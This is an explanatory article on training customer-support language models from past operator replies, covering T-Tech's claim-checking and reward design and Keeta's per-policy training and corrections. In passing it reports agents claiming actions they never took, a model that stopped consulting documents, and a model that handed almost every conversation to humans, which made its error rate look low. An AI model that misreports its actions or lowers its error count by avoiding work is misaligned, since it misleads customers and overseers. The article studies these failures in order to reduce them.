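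In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the loss of old facts in Qwen and Llama models, and the main cause seems to be interference between similar names. After training on a mixture of known and unknown facts, the models' accuracy on other facts they had known fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Many researchers had suspected that models were learning a habit of answering without knowing, in which case any unfamiliar fact should do the same harm. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught a model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, like "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were codes.

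Support policies contain many near-duplicates, such as the rules for returning unworn shoes, sale shoes and shoes from a promotion. If interference works the same way with these rules, training on old replies about one could disturb what the model has learned about another. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that the words of newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A model trained on many replies containing "30 days" might give that figure when someone asks how long a repair takes.

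The habit of answering probably plays some part too. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model could answer before, so their test provides little evidence about how it handles questions it never could. The experiment by Becker and colleagues is more relevant because it included refusals, and models trained on unknown claims almost stopped declining to answer.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested a remedy that could suit a company that wants a model to learn its operators' manner but not their facts. They updated only the model's attention layers, which relate words to one another, and froze the rest. The model still learned the question-and-answer format, but only 1% of the unknown facts, compared with about 95% in ordinary fine-tuning. It is unclear whether this would keep the model from learning a rule that appears 9,000 times in the archive, since each fact in the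 experiment stood alone. They also tested self-distillation, which keeps the model's answers close to those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of old facts to about 2 points and still let the model learn new ones, but it provides no way to determine whether an old or a new fact is current.

### An experiment still to run

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on support conversations from before and after a known policy change and then counted which rule it gave to customers. The studies above show that models copy unsupported statements and that learning new facts can damage what they learned earlier. A model will probably give an outdated return period if most of its training replies did. This is an inference, but a strong one, because it follows from what the training procedure optimises.

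*BabelSafe* (2026) comes closest, though in a different field. It describes a model that judges whether messages break content rules, trained in two stages with new rules introduced in the second. The model did about equally well on rules from both stages; on the simplest type of query, its F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, was 0.97 for each. But its input included the relevant rules, so it didn't have to remember which ones applied. Stoianov and colleagues ran their support model in an eight-day controlled trial and monitored it for about five weeks afterwards, but they say this doesn't establish how well it would cope with changed product rules.

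The missing experiment would be fairly easy for a company that knows when it changed a rule. It could build several training sets of the same size, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the replies from before the change, fine-tune the same base model on each, and test each model on current customer questions. If the mixture argument is right, the probability of the old answer should rise with the share of old replies. If the probability is lower than that share, this would suggest that the models infer the date from clues in the questions, or that the base model had already learned the current rule. A higher probability would suggest amplification of the kind Dziri and colleagues observed. To test the effect of missing context, the company could train one model with the account notes and approvals in the input and another without them, then compare how often each grants an exception that nobody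 approved.

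## A bank's check of its operators' replies against its records

Before training a support model on old replies, a company can check which claims in them it can still back up. Stoianov and colleagues did this at T-Tech, the technology group behind the Russian bank T-Bank, when they built a support model for referral programmes. An AI agent called Walker split the operators' replies into single claims and looked for evidence for each one. The team used the claims without evidence to find gaps in the support model's documents and data, and made the claims with evidence part of the reward that trained the model.

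The bank pays a customer's bonus only after the invited friend has applied for one of its products and completed certain steps. Customers write in when a bonus is late or the friend's application doesn't appear.

### How Walker checks a reply

Walker runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and never talks to customers. It compares replies with the two kinds of evidence that the support model can use. One is a knowledge base containing ten documents with the rules of the offers, a collection of frequently asked questions, and reference cards on matters like where to find the referral page in the app. The other is customer data from the bank's systems, such as application status, bonus amount and payment deadline.

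Suppose an operator wrote, "Your friend's application went through on Monday. The bonus is 500 roubles and should arrive within ten days. I've asked my colleagues to speed it up. Which number did your friend apply with?" Walker would treat this reply as four claims and a question. The Monday approval and the 500 roubles should be in the customer's data, and the ten-day period should be in the rules. The request to colleagues is probably in neither.

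Walker labels each claim "supported", "partially supported" or "not found", and notes where any evidence is. A fourth label, "not checked", excludes an item from the count. It also judges whether the operator had reason to ask the question, since the friend's number may already be on file.

None of the labels means "contradicted". If the rules gave 20 days for the payment instead of ten, the operator's claim would get the same kind of label as if the rules gave no deadline.

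In the main run, Walker checked 8,680 claims and 530 questions from 2,760 replies. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims and judged 93.2% of the questions justified, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved items. A company that threw out every reply with an unresolved item would lose almost half of its replies, along with all the supported claims in them, which is a good reason to check claims rather than whole replies.

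Before the main run, the team did three others, and between runs it revised the knowledge base. The table gives its size in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. "Items" are claims and questions together.

| Run | Knowledge base (thousand tokens) | Replies | Items per reply | Items supported | Replies with nothing unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 34.1 | 200 | 3.9 | 60.0% | 46.0% |
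| Expanded sample | 43.6 | 1,230 | 4.1 | 64.9% | 43.8% |
| Draft knowledge base | 48.3 | 1,090 | 5.0 | 62.8% | 30.3% |
| Revised knowledge base | 46.9 | 2,760 | 3.3 | 75.9% | 54.8% |

Better documents explain only part of the improvement in the last run. The team also changed Walker's instructions along the way, and early versions left out the operators' questions, which mostly pass the check. The last run also found fewer items per reply, so a reply was more likely to have nothing unresolved.

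### What the documents and data lacked

That left roughly 2,190 claims without full support. About 1,130 of them concerned the customer's own case. The data was missing, incomplete or ambiguous, so Walker couldn't confirm, for example, which application or deadline a reply referred to. Another 580 or so stated general rules or instructions that weren't in the documents. The remaining 480 concerned the support desk's own rules, such as whether it can reconsider a decision or when it will respond.

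One unsupported claim was that the status shown for a promotion can take up to 96 hours to change after a customer has met all the requirements. Walker found no evidence for this and labelled it "not found". In the review that followed, an editor added the rule to the knowledge base. The operators had known a real rule that the support model could not look up, and a filter that deleted unsupported claims would have deleted it.

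Walker's findings go into a report that groups claims by the information they are missing and counts the conversations affected. For each group of knowledge-base gaps, an editor reads five examples and searches the company's documents. If the documents don't have the answer, the editor asks the team responsible for the product and writes down the rule. Gaps in customer data go to developers, who can give the support model new ways to look things up. Missing guidance on conduct can go into the model's instructions. The team then runs Walker again on fresh conversations and stops when a run finds nothing new, even if some claims still lack support.

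Stoianov and colleagues estimate that it took one working day to analyse a report, about five days to do the editing and about a week to develop new tools. But this was for one kind of request, and the editor could ask colleagues who knew the rules. An archive that covers a whole company over ten years would need many such rounds, and some of the people who knew the old rules would have left.

Airbnb collects similar information from the operators themselves. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 operators flagged policies and unwritten best practices that they relied on but that the support model hadn't found. Reviewers' agreement with the flags was 76.5% when operators made them during the conversation and 63.9% when they made them afterwards. Waiting made little difference for the other kinds of feedback. Walker has to work out long after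 the event what an operator's statement was based on, so its task is probably harder than that of an operator who has just made the statement.

### Unsupported claims and wrong ones

The team tuned Walker to miss as few gaps as possible, which meant accepting more false alarms. In a test on 100 examples, its recall was 0.90, so it found 90% of the real gaps. Its precision was 0.66, so about a third of what it flagged wasn't a gap, sometimes because the evidence was there and Walker had failed to find it.

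If these rates also hold for the main run, about 1,450 of the 2,190 flagged claims lacked full support, and Walker missed about 160 others. The true share of claims without full support would then be 18 to 19% rather than 25%. This is only a rough estimate because the test used just 100 examples.

Even a real gap doesn't mean the operator was wrong, as the 96-hour rule shows. Manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the inspected examples. Stoianov and colleagues did not measure the rate in the whole archive.

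All three categories of flagged claims could contain improvised commitments, though how many is unknown. The servicing rules are the most likely to contain them, since "we'll look at your case again" may be a standard right of appeal or a favor from one operator. A promise to pay a bonus despite a missed deadline could appear as a gap in the customer's data if a supervisor approved it elsewhere. A workaround that operators share could look like a rule that nobody had documented.

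The study doesn't count superseded policies separately either. Each run compared all its replies with a single version of the knowledge base. An expired rule would normally be counted as an unsupported claim, along with real rules that nobody had written down. If the knowledge base were out of date, Walker would label the expired rule "supported". Stoianov and colleagues say that their checks show that the available sources support a claim, not that the sources are correct or complete.

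This could go wrong if the invented shoe shop ran Walker on its whole archive with the current 14-day rule in the knowledge base. The 30-day rule would come up in thousands of old conversations and would probably be the largest gap in the report. An editor who joined last month might read five examples that all agree and add the old rule to the documents. Asking the team that sets the return policy would prevent this, but a long list of consistent examples makes asking seem less necessary.

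### A reward built on verified claims

The team trained the support model, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, with a method called GRPO. For each of 4,270 past conversations, the model produced eight different responses, looking up documents and customer data as it went, and AI judges scored them. Training then made the model more likely to give responses that scored above the average of the eight and less likely to give the others. The operator's reply affected the scores, but the model didn't learn to reproduce it.

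With slightly simplified notation, the final reward is

R = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × (1 − 0.6v) × t

- *p* is precision, or how well the evidence that the model looked up in this conversation supports the claims in its answer. The operator's reply plays no part in it.
- *c* is coverage, or how fully the answer includes the operator's verified claims. The team normally caps it according to how well the answer meets the customer's need. If the operator's reply had no verified claims, the customer's need alone determines *c*.
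- *q* is the share of the relevant sections of the knowledge base that the model retrieved, where the relevant sections are those that support the operator's verified claims. It is zero when the claims don't depend on any.
- *v* measures how badly the answer breaks the rules of conduct, from 0 to 1. Even the worst violation leaves 40% of the reward.
- *t* is 1 unless the model generates far too much text or ends its work in the wrong format, in which case it is lower.

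The operator's claims affect the reward through both *c* and *q*. The team counts only verified claims because the others may rest on things that only the operator could see or do. If all claims counted and an operator had told a customer that a colleague would release the bonus on Friday, coverage would reward the model for repeating this to the next customer with a similar problem, while precision would penalize it.

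The team tested this choice by training with different rewards and comparing the results on 500 conversations that the bank's old bot had passed to operators. An AI judge flagged a text answer if it contained an unsupported statement, distorted or contradicted the evidence, or broke a response requirement. The team's "hallucination rate" is the share of answers flagged. "Intent match" is the share of responses that, according to another judge, addressed the customer's need.

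| Reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Coverage of all claims only | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Precision and coverage of verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Precision and coverage of all claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% |

Using only verified claims lowered the hallucination rate from 39.1% to 32.5%, but it also lowered intent match by about four points. Some of that drop may not be a real loss, because the intent judge doesn't check facts, and a reply with an invented payment date still addresses a question about when the money will come.

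Most of the remaining fall, from 32.5% to 8.6%, came from other changes. In the early runs, the model had almost stopped retrieving documents from the knowledge base and answered from memorised patterns. The team added the term with *q* to reward retrieval, which reduced the rate to 26.7%. Answering from memory would be particularly harmful after a policy change, because the model can't find the new rule in documents it doesn't open.

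A penalty for breaking the rules of conduct brought the rate down to 17.2%. A true answer can still break these rules, for example by telling an invited friend how much the person who invited them will earn.

The next change was to how the reward combines precision (*p*) and coverage (*c*). The early rewards used their harmonic mean, 2*pc*/(*p* + *c*), which treats the two equally. An answer with half of the verified claims and no unsupported ones (*p* = 1, *c* = 0.5) therefore scored 0.67, the same as an answer with all of the verified claims and an equal number of unsupported ones (*p* = 0.5, *c* = 1). The final formula, before the bonus and penalties, gives the first answer 0.65 and the second 0.5. The change lowered the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%.

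The team then replaced the general penalty for misconduct with ten specific checks, drawn from assessors' comments on 674 answers. The operators' replies, besides supplying facts, served as a standard of conduct, because the team kept a check only if the model failed it clearly more often than human operators did. The hallucination rate fell again, to 8.1%, and intent match rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. A final adjustment for overlong and malformed output made little difference.

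Other research supports the trade-off between precision and coverage. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write long answers to general questions. Rewarding only supported statements raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 41%, but the answers covered less of what the question called for. Rewarding only coverage increased coverage but lowered the share of fully supported answers to 10%.

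Unusually, T-Tech's reward takes its list of things to cover from a human operator's reply, once that reply has been checked. Wang and colleagues had language models write a checklist for each question, while *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses no list and gives more credit for more supported claims. The checked reply contains the facts that someone with experience thought this customer needed. It may also leave out something important, and the model then gets no credit for adding it.

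Gains from such rewards can be hard to reproduce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated training with a factuality reward on a smaller budget and found only about a tenth of the published gains in precision, along with less detailed answers. T-Tech's results come from one company's private data, which outsiders cannot use to repeat the training.

### Rewritten replies as training targets

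Stoianov and colleagues also tried a simpler approach than designing a reward. They gave a language model each operator's reply, the labels for its claims and the supporting evidence, and had it remove the unsupported parts while keeping the operator's style. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the rewritten replies.

The fine-tuned model had an intent match of only 55.2%, and the judge flagged 23.7% of its answers. This is probably because the rewriting often removed what the customer needed. Suppose an operator wrote, "Your friend applied on the website, so the system didn't link the application to you. I've linked it now, and you'll get the bonus." If the second sentence is unsupported, the rewritten reply explains the problem but offers no solution. Every claim in it is true, but the customer would have to write again. The team didn't separately check whether the rewritten replies were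 still useful, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Rewriting has worked better elsewhere. For *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), people edited more than 21,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. This was one of the collections full of unsupported statements in the study of conversational models described earlier. After the edits, 94.4% of replies in a checked sample kept to their source. Models trained on the edited conversations were more faithful to their sources, and human judges found them more cooperative and engaging.

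The editors had more freedom than T-Tech's rewriting model. They could have the speaker admit not knowing something and then offer another fact from the source, and they could change the other person's next message to fit. One interesting fact can replace another in a chat about surfing, but someone waiting for a bonus needs the particular fact they asked for.

The team decided that a good replacement would often require new lookups, or a handoff to an operator instead of an answer, which was close to generating a new response from scratch. So they had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, use the support model's own tools to handle real past conversations, and used its work as training data.

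### The final model against the supervised baseline

That training produced the study's supervised baseline. It learned from 8,178 complete records of GPT-5.5's lookups, answers and other decisions, after a judge had removed those with flagged answers. No model in the study learned from raw operator replies, so comparing the baseline with the final model can't show how much worse a model fine-tuned directly on T-Tech's archive would have been.

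On the 500 test conversations, the two models compare as follows.

| | Supervised baseline | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Intent match | 80.4% | 71.5% |
| Conversations with a text answer | 60.2% | 88.9% |

The hallucination rate covers only text answers, and the final model gave many more of them. In 1,000 conversations, the baseline would give about 600 answers, of which 82 would be flagged. The final model would give about 890, of which 76 would be flagged. The final model would therefore give almost 300 more unflagged answers, with nearly the same number flagged. The baseline scored higher on intent match partly because it asked a question, handed the customer over or left the referral topic when that was appropriate.

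The part of the hallucination rate most relevant to old policies is the outside-knowledge flag, which marks statements that don't come from the evidence the model looked up. The judge flagged 6.0% of the baseline's answers and 0.8% of the final model's. Distortions of the evidence fell much less, from 10.2% to 8.0%. Stoianov and colleagues use the 96-hour rule as an example of distortion. A model might find the rule and then tell the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours, when the rule is only about the status.

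GPT-5.5 was the judge in both training and testing, so the final model could have learned to give answers that GPT-5.5 in particular scores well. But three other judge models, two of them from other companies, also flagged fewer of the final model's answers than of the baseline's. On a second sample of 500 conversations from two weeks later, the final model's hallucination rate was 7.1%, compared with 11.2% for the baseline.

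Access to the right documents alone was not enough. Before training, even with the same lookup tools and hand-tuned instructions, Qwen3.6-27B gave answers that the judge flagged 68.6% of the time. An automated search for better instructions reduced this only to 58.6%.

### Trials with customers

In a nine-day trial with 19,118 customers, the team compared several candidates with the bank's old bot, which led customers through fixed branches of questions and prepared answers. The final model closed 84.4% of conversations without an operator, compared with 82.2% for the supervised baseline and 63.3% for the old bot. Expert assessors, who didn't know which system had written which answers, reviewed 800 conversations per model. They found claims that the available evidence didn't support in 0.6% of the final model's answers and 5.0% of the baseline's, close to the rates for outside knowledge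 in the offline test. They found critical errors in 0.9% of the final model's conversations and 3.1% of the baseline's.

The trial also included a model that the team had rewarded for answering like the operators. An AI judge using templates for good replies preferred this model's answers to the final model's in 74% of its decisions. But with real customers the model closed only 78.6% of conversations, a smaller share than either of the other trained models, so resemblance to a good operator's reply was a poor guide to whether an answer resolved the customer's issue.

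The main trial then compared the final model with the old bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. The share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operators spent 30% less time per customer. Fewer customers came back within 24 hours (21.9%, compared with 25.6%), which suggests that the rise in closed conversations wasn't mainly due to customers giving up. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the new system's interactions and 25.9% of the old bot's. Customers rated the new system slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

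These results are for the whole system, which includes the revised knowledge base and new lookup tools as well as the training. The old bot lacked much of this, so the trial doesn't show how much the claim checking contributed. During about five weeks of monitoring after the launch, the weekly average share of conversations closed without an operator stayed between 84% and 88%. Reviewers recorded some kind of error in 12% of the 13,615 consultations they checked in the first 25 days.

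The evidence covers one subject, in one language, at one company. The support model could look things up but not change anything in a customer's account, so it never had to decide itself whether to grant an exception. Stoianov and colleagues did not test what happens when the bank changes a rule after training. The model's training to consult the knowledge base should help, but it was also trained on thousands of conversations in which the old rule was correct.

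## A food-delivery company's training on several policy versions

T-Tech checked all its old replies against a single version of its rules. Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, instead keeps each support conversation with the rules its model received during it, and trains on both. The system, which Jiang and colleagues call CARE, handles problems such as missing items, late couriers and refunds in Brazil, Hong Kong, Saudi Arabia and four other Gulf states.

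Keeta's support desk had been running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the company wanted to replace it with a smaller model of its own. The new model, CARE-31B, started as Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT. The team first trained it on past conversations that GPT-5.4 had handled, then had it serve real customers and repeatedly trained it on corrections of its mistakes. Keeta kept revising its SOPs, tools and instructions during this time, so the right answer to a question could depend on the week the customer asked it.

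### The rule as part of the input

Jiang and colleagues write the model's operating context as

c = (s, w, p)

where *s* is the SOP, *w* the available tools and the formats they require, and *p* the other instructions in the prompt. The model reads all three along with the conversation so far. The tools belong in the context because a model can truthfully write "I've refunded the shipping" only if it has a refund tool and has just used it.

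In the invented shoe shop, a customer asked in month 10 how long the return period was, and the operator answered "30 days". If the shop turns this exchange into a training example with only the question as input, training links the question to "30 days", and training on the whole archive produces the 75% preference described earlier for the old rule. If the input also contains the rule in force in month 10, "Customers may return shoes within 30 days", training can link the answer to that rule instead.

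The 3,000 newer conversations would have the 14-day rule in their inputs and "14 days" as the answer. A model that ignored the rules and always said "30 days" would get 3,000 of the 12,000 examples wrong, while one that repeated the number in the rule would get them all right. Training therefore favours repeating the number in the rule, so the shop can keep its old replies as they are. Updating those replies to "14 days" while leaving the 30-day rule in the input would do harm, because each of those examples would reward the model for contradicting the rule in its input.

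The argument depends on training with more than one version of the policy. If the shop trained only on the 9,000 older conversations, all with the 30-day rule in the input, a model that always output "30 days" would fit them just as well as one that used the rule in its input. Nobody would notice the difference until the shop changed the rule. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep examples from superseded SOPs and don't rewrite them to match the latest one. They judge each corrected answer by the SOP in its own input.

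Two versions may still be too few, because a model could learn to recognise each text and recall its number without reading the number in the text. The shop would find this out only by testing the model on a third text, such as one with a 21-day period.

Adding the rule to the input also doesn't make an exception a good example. If the input gives a 30-day limit and the operator accepted a pair on day 41, the reply contradicts the input, whatever the policy is today. The reply would make sense only if the input also included the supervisor's approval. A company that trains this way still has to find replies that broke the policy in force when they were written.

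### Choosing conversations to learn from

For the first phase of training, Keeta's software removes duplicates and rejects conversations with language errors, such as words from an unrelated language. It also rejects conversations that are too long for the model rather than shortening them, because a cut could remove the information a decision depended on.

A language model then compares what the agent (the AI system handling the conversation) said and did with the tool results and order records. It might find that the agent followed the procedure for a missing item when the whole order had failed to arrive, or that the agent claimed to have contacted a courier when the log contains no such action. The model labels each conversation "no problem", "problem" or, if the answer depends on information missing from the log, "inconclusive". Only conversations labeled "no problem" go into the training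 data.

A low satisfaction rating, a long exchange or a request for a human isn't enough to reject a conversation. Jiang and colleagues point out that most customers never leave a rating and that those who do may be reacting to a late courier, the refund policy or the food. A customer who asks for a refund outside the rules may give one star to a correct refusal. Discarding such conversations would leave too high a share in which the agent gave in, as happened with the shoe shop's satisfaction filter.

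Ratings are treated with the same caution in the inspection of CARE-31B's own conversations. On 1 August 2026, a customer in Saudi Arabia wrote that they had cancelled an order because the driver was late and still hadn't got their money back. The agent asked the customer to confirm the order, but the system displayed one from a different restaurant, and the agent never gave the status of the refund. The SOP allowed nothing else, because the agent had looked for the order and received no order number, though the exchange looks like poor service. The first review found fault with the analysis of the case, and after revisions a second review classed the conversation as expected behaviour.

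In another conversation from that day, a customer had paid for an order that the system never confirmed. The customer named the restaurant, but the agent reported on an old order from a different one. The customer corrected the agent, who acknowledged the mistake, but the confirmation card still showed the old order. The SOP required the agent to ask for the new order after a correction and not reuse the old result, so the reviewer confirmed this conversation as a failure. Both conversations could easily have received low satisfaction scores, but the inspectors could tell them apart because they had the SOP and the tool results.

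Jiang and colleagues designed the first phase's screening to be right when it flags a problem, which usually means missing some others, and they don't report how many defective conversations got through. They balanced the admitted conversations by region and type of request, because a single type made up 37.8% of an early sample, but not by policy version. If the shoe shop did the same, three-quarters of its examples would still come from the 30-day period. That matters less when the rule is in the input, but the model would get less practice with the newer rule.

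### Human operators as models of wording

The team's first training set contained only GPT-5.4's conversations. These generally followed the procedures but could sound formulaic, especially when a customer was upset. The team next tried adding complete conversations by human operators, and then inserting individual operator messages into GPT-5.4's conversations. The team inserted these messages to make the tone warmer, but they could add steps the AI agent had never taken and facts only a human operator could know. Operators had different permissions from the agent, and their cases could be at a different stage of the process.

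In the current version, no operator message enters the training data verbatim. A language model may rewrite GPT-5.4's messages using an operator's message as a style guide, but only if another model has judged that the operator faced the same situation and took the same action. The number and order of messages, the actions, the tool calls and the results all stay the same. The team excludes some material from use as a style guide, such as empty apologies, requests for a rating and stock closing phrases.

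Suppose GPT-5.4 wrote "I have submitted your refund request", and an operator in a similar case wrote "I know how annoying it is to wait an hour for dinner. I've submitted the refund request, and I've added a voucher." The rewritten message could begin with the operator's first sentence, but it couldn't mention the voucher, because the AI agent didn't issue one.

This doesn't rule out every improvised promise. "You'll get your refund" could become "You'll get your refund today" without changing the protected actions and tool results. A further check restores the original conversation if it finds that the rewriting introduced risks, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how often it misses them. They list seven successive versions of the training data but don't compare the resulting models. The case for using operators only as models of wording is therefore based on the operators' different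 permissions, without a measurement of how much harm the earlier versions did.

Keeta's method also has a drawback, which is that it discards undocumented rules that operators mention, along with the promises. T-Tech found its undocumented 96-hour rule because an operator had mentioned it. Under Keeta's method, an unwritten rule has to get into the SOP some other way. For example, an inspector can trace a failure to a gap in the SOP, and the people responsible for the SOP can then fill it.

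### From a failure to a correction

The model that came out of this first phase, V0, handled 93.0% of simulated cases correctly, compared with 79.0% for the untrained Gemma model. But inspectors confirmed a failure in 6.42% of its simulated conversations. That was more than for GPT-5.4 (4.60%) and even for untrained Gemma (5.59%), and the share of satisfied customers was 4.6 percentage points lower than GPT-5.4's. Jiang and colleagues think that imitating past conversations taught the model the business process but not how to avoid mistakes that appear only when it acts on its own. After an early mistake, for instance, it may face a situation that GPT-5.4 never got into. (Gemma's lower failure rate may be partly misleading, since a model that attempts less has fewer chances to go wrong.)

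The second phase corrects such mistakes one at a time. An external AI model inspects CARE-31B's conversations with customers, and an independent reviewer checks each suspected failure. If the cause was an ambiguous SOP or a broken tool, the people responsible for it fix it and the case doesn't go into training. This keeps the support model from learning to work around a bad rule that somebody could rewrite.

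In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a tool reported only that an order was "not picked up", but the model told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The repair would go as follows, with some invented details.

1. **Find the first wrong decision.** The customer asks where dinner is, the model checks the order, and it then makes the unsupported claim about the restaurant. The conversation may contain other mistakes later on, but this is the first.
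2. **Cut the conversation there.** The new training input ends just before the wrong reply. It includes the customer's question, the tool result and the SOP in force at the time. It leaves out the rest of the conversation, which might have gone differently after a correct reply.
3. **Write the smallest correction that the input supports.** GPT-5.6-Sol sees the failed reply and a diagnosis of the problem, and proposes "The courier hasn't picked up your order yet." If later records show that the food was ready at 7:40, it still can't include this, because the support model had no way of knowing it. The correction also has to follow the SOP from the time of the conversation, even if Keeta has since changed it.
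4. **Verify the correction.** Software checks that only the one decision has changed and that any tool call has a valid format. An independent verifier then judges whether the model was really at fault, whether the correction fixes the problem, and whether it complies with the old SOP. A correction that fails any of the checks doesn't go into training.

In the last step, the team trains the support model using on-policy self-distillation, which involves two copies of the model. The student is the copy being trained and receives only the shortened input. The teacher is a frozen copy from the start of the round, which also receives the diagnosis and the verified correction. The student generates a new reply, and both copies give probabilities for each token in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

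The loss at a token, which training tries to reduce, is

ℓ = max(0, Σᵥ q(v) × [log q(v) − log p(v)])

where *p* is the student's probability for a possible next token *v*, *q* is the teacher's, and the sum covers the 32 tokens that the teacher considers most likely. Suppose the student has written "Your order hasn't been", and the only plausible next words are "picked" and "prepared". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. Where the two copies agree, as they probably do on "Your order", the loss is close to zero. Most of the training therefore goes into the few words that the correction affects, and the student doesn't have to copy GPT-5.6-Sol's phrasing.

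Giving the teacher information that the student lacks can bring back the averaging problem from ordinary imitation. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for self-distillation with a loss in the same direction as Keeta's. If the shoe shop showed the return rule only to the teacher, the student would again learn a mixture of "30 days" and "14 days".

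In CARE, the student's input also includes the SOP, and the correction can't assert anything that the input doesn't support. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, considers hidden information safe if the student could work it out from what it sees in use, and CARE's design fits this test. For example, a model can infer from "not picked up" that the courier hasn't collected the food, but it can't infer a supervisor's approval that nobody recorded.

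### Results over five rounds

Keeta made five rounds of corrections between the end of July and October 2026, which produced versions V1 to V5. The team tested them on 559 simulated cases derived from the latest SOP, each with a simulated customer and order records. To pass, a model had to take the required steps, avoid anything forbidden and leave the order in the right state, so merely saying it had issued a refund wasn't enough. Inspectors then examined the same conversations for mistakes in individual replies. The bad-case rate is the share of conversations with a confirmed failure. The last column compares the share of 4- and 5-star ratings from real customers with the share GPT-5.4 received over the same period.

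| Model | Simulated cases passed | Bad cases | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

V5 had less than half as many bad cases as GPT-5.4, although it passed slightly fewer of the simulated cases. Customers were about equally satisfied with the new model and the old one, since the small leads for V4 and V5 could easily be due to chance.

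The bad-case rate is a lower bound, because it counts only failures that the inspectors found and confirmed. The 1.97% corresponds to 11 conversations, and the offline results have no confidence intervals. Engineers also changed the software around the model between versions, so the training may not account for the whole improvement. The comparison with GPT-5.4 in the same period is more reliable, since those changes applied to both models.

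The company calls this process "recursive self-improvement", but it is less automatic than the term suggests. External AI models find the failures, decide who was at fault and write the corrections, and a person has to approve each release.

### Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections

After removing near-duplicates, the team had only 280 corrections left for the last round. It used them to compare self-distillation with two simpler methods, starting from V4 each time: supervised fine-tuning on the corrected replies, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the corrected reply to the original mistake.

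After supervised fine-tuning, the model issued one tool call after another, and the team stopped it after a preliminary test with a single case. The model trained on preferences learned to pass customers to a human in its first reply and handled only 15.1% of the simulated cases correctly. A company that counted only wrong answers would still have chosen this model, because its bad-case rate was 1.88%, slightly lower than V5's. The rate was low because handing conversations over left the model little opportunity to make mistakes.

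Jiang and colleagues attribute both failures to the small number of examples. The same kind of supervised fine-tuning had worked in the first phase, with roughly 15,000 conversations. A few hundred fixed replies can change a model's behaviour well beyond the mistakes they correct, whereas the self-distillation teacher stays close to what the model already does.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning must fail on a small set. It didn't test a gentler version, such as one that mixed the corrections with older conversations or updated only part of the model. A set of 280 corrections would be realistic for a company that fixes its support model every few weeks, so those alternatives would be worth testing.

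### The untested benefit of mixing versions

CARE's two published ablations each vary one part of the training and compare the results. One varies the training method and the other the details of the loss. All the runs use the same 280 corrections, so neither ablation isolates the effect of mixing policy versions. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many SOP versions the corrections cover or how much the versions differ. They tested the models only on the latest SOP and acknowledge that the benefit of mixing is "argued rather than measured".

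The fall from 6.42% to 1.97% is therefore evidence for the correction process as a whole. The mixing may have helped, made no difference, or done slight harm that the other corrections outweighed. The failures used in the five rounds also come from less than three months of service, which is a much easier test than an archive whose rules have changed many times over ten years. A company has a strong reason to put the right SOP in each input, because the correct answer depends on it. It has less reason so far to prefer old examples to an equal number of recent ones, though old examples are useful if recent ones are scarce.

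A study of AI agents that use websites gives some support for mixing versions. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of the same three sites, each in the style of a different period, and trained small models to complete tasks on them. Before this training, a Qwen model completed 23.0% of tasks on the sixth version. Training on only the first version lowered this to 12.9%, and training on only the fifth lowered it to 17.8%. Training on all five earlier versions raised it to 29.7%.

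But the models that saw five versions apparently also saw about five times as many examples, and Ishmam and Marino found that more examples helped on their own. A variant of the model that reasons at length before acting did slightly worse after training on five versions (27.9%) than with no training (29.5%). A website's layout is also only a loose analogy for a company's rules.

Work on guardrails, models that check whether content breaks a set of rules, gives a similar reason to vary the rules. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that image-checking models trained under one fixed policy did badly on policies they hadn't seen and often lost some of their general ability to follow instructions.

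Keeping old examples may also teach the model to rely on the policy it is given instead of its memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites findings that training on answers a model has already memorised makes it rely more on memory and less on the text it receives. Examples that contradict its memory have the opposite effect. Once a support model has learned the 14-day rule, an old conversation with the 30-day rule in its input would be such an example, because the model can get it right only by using the rule in its input.

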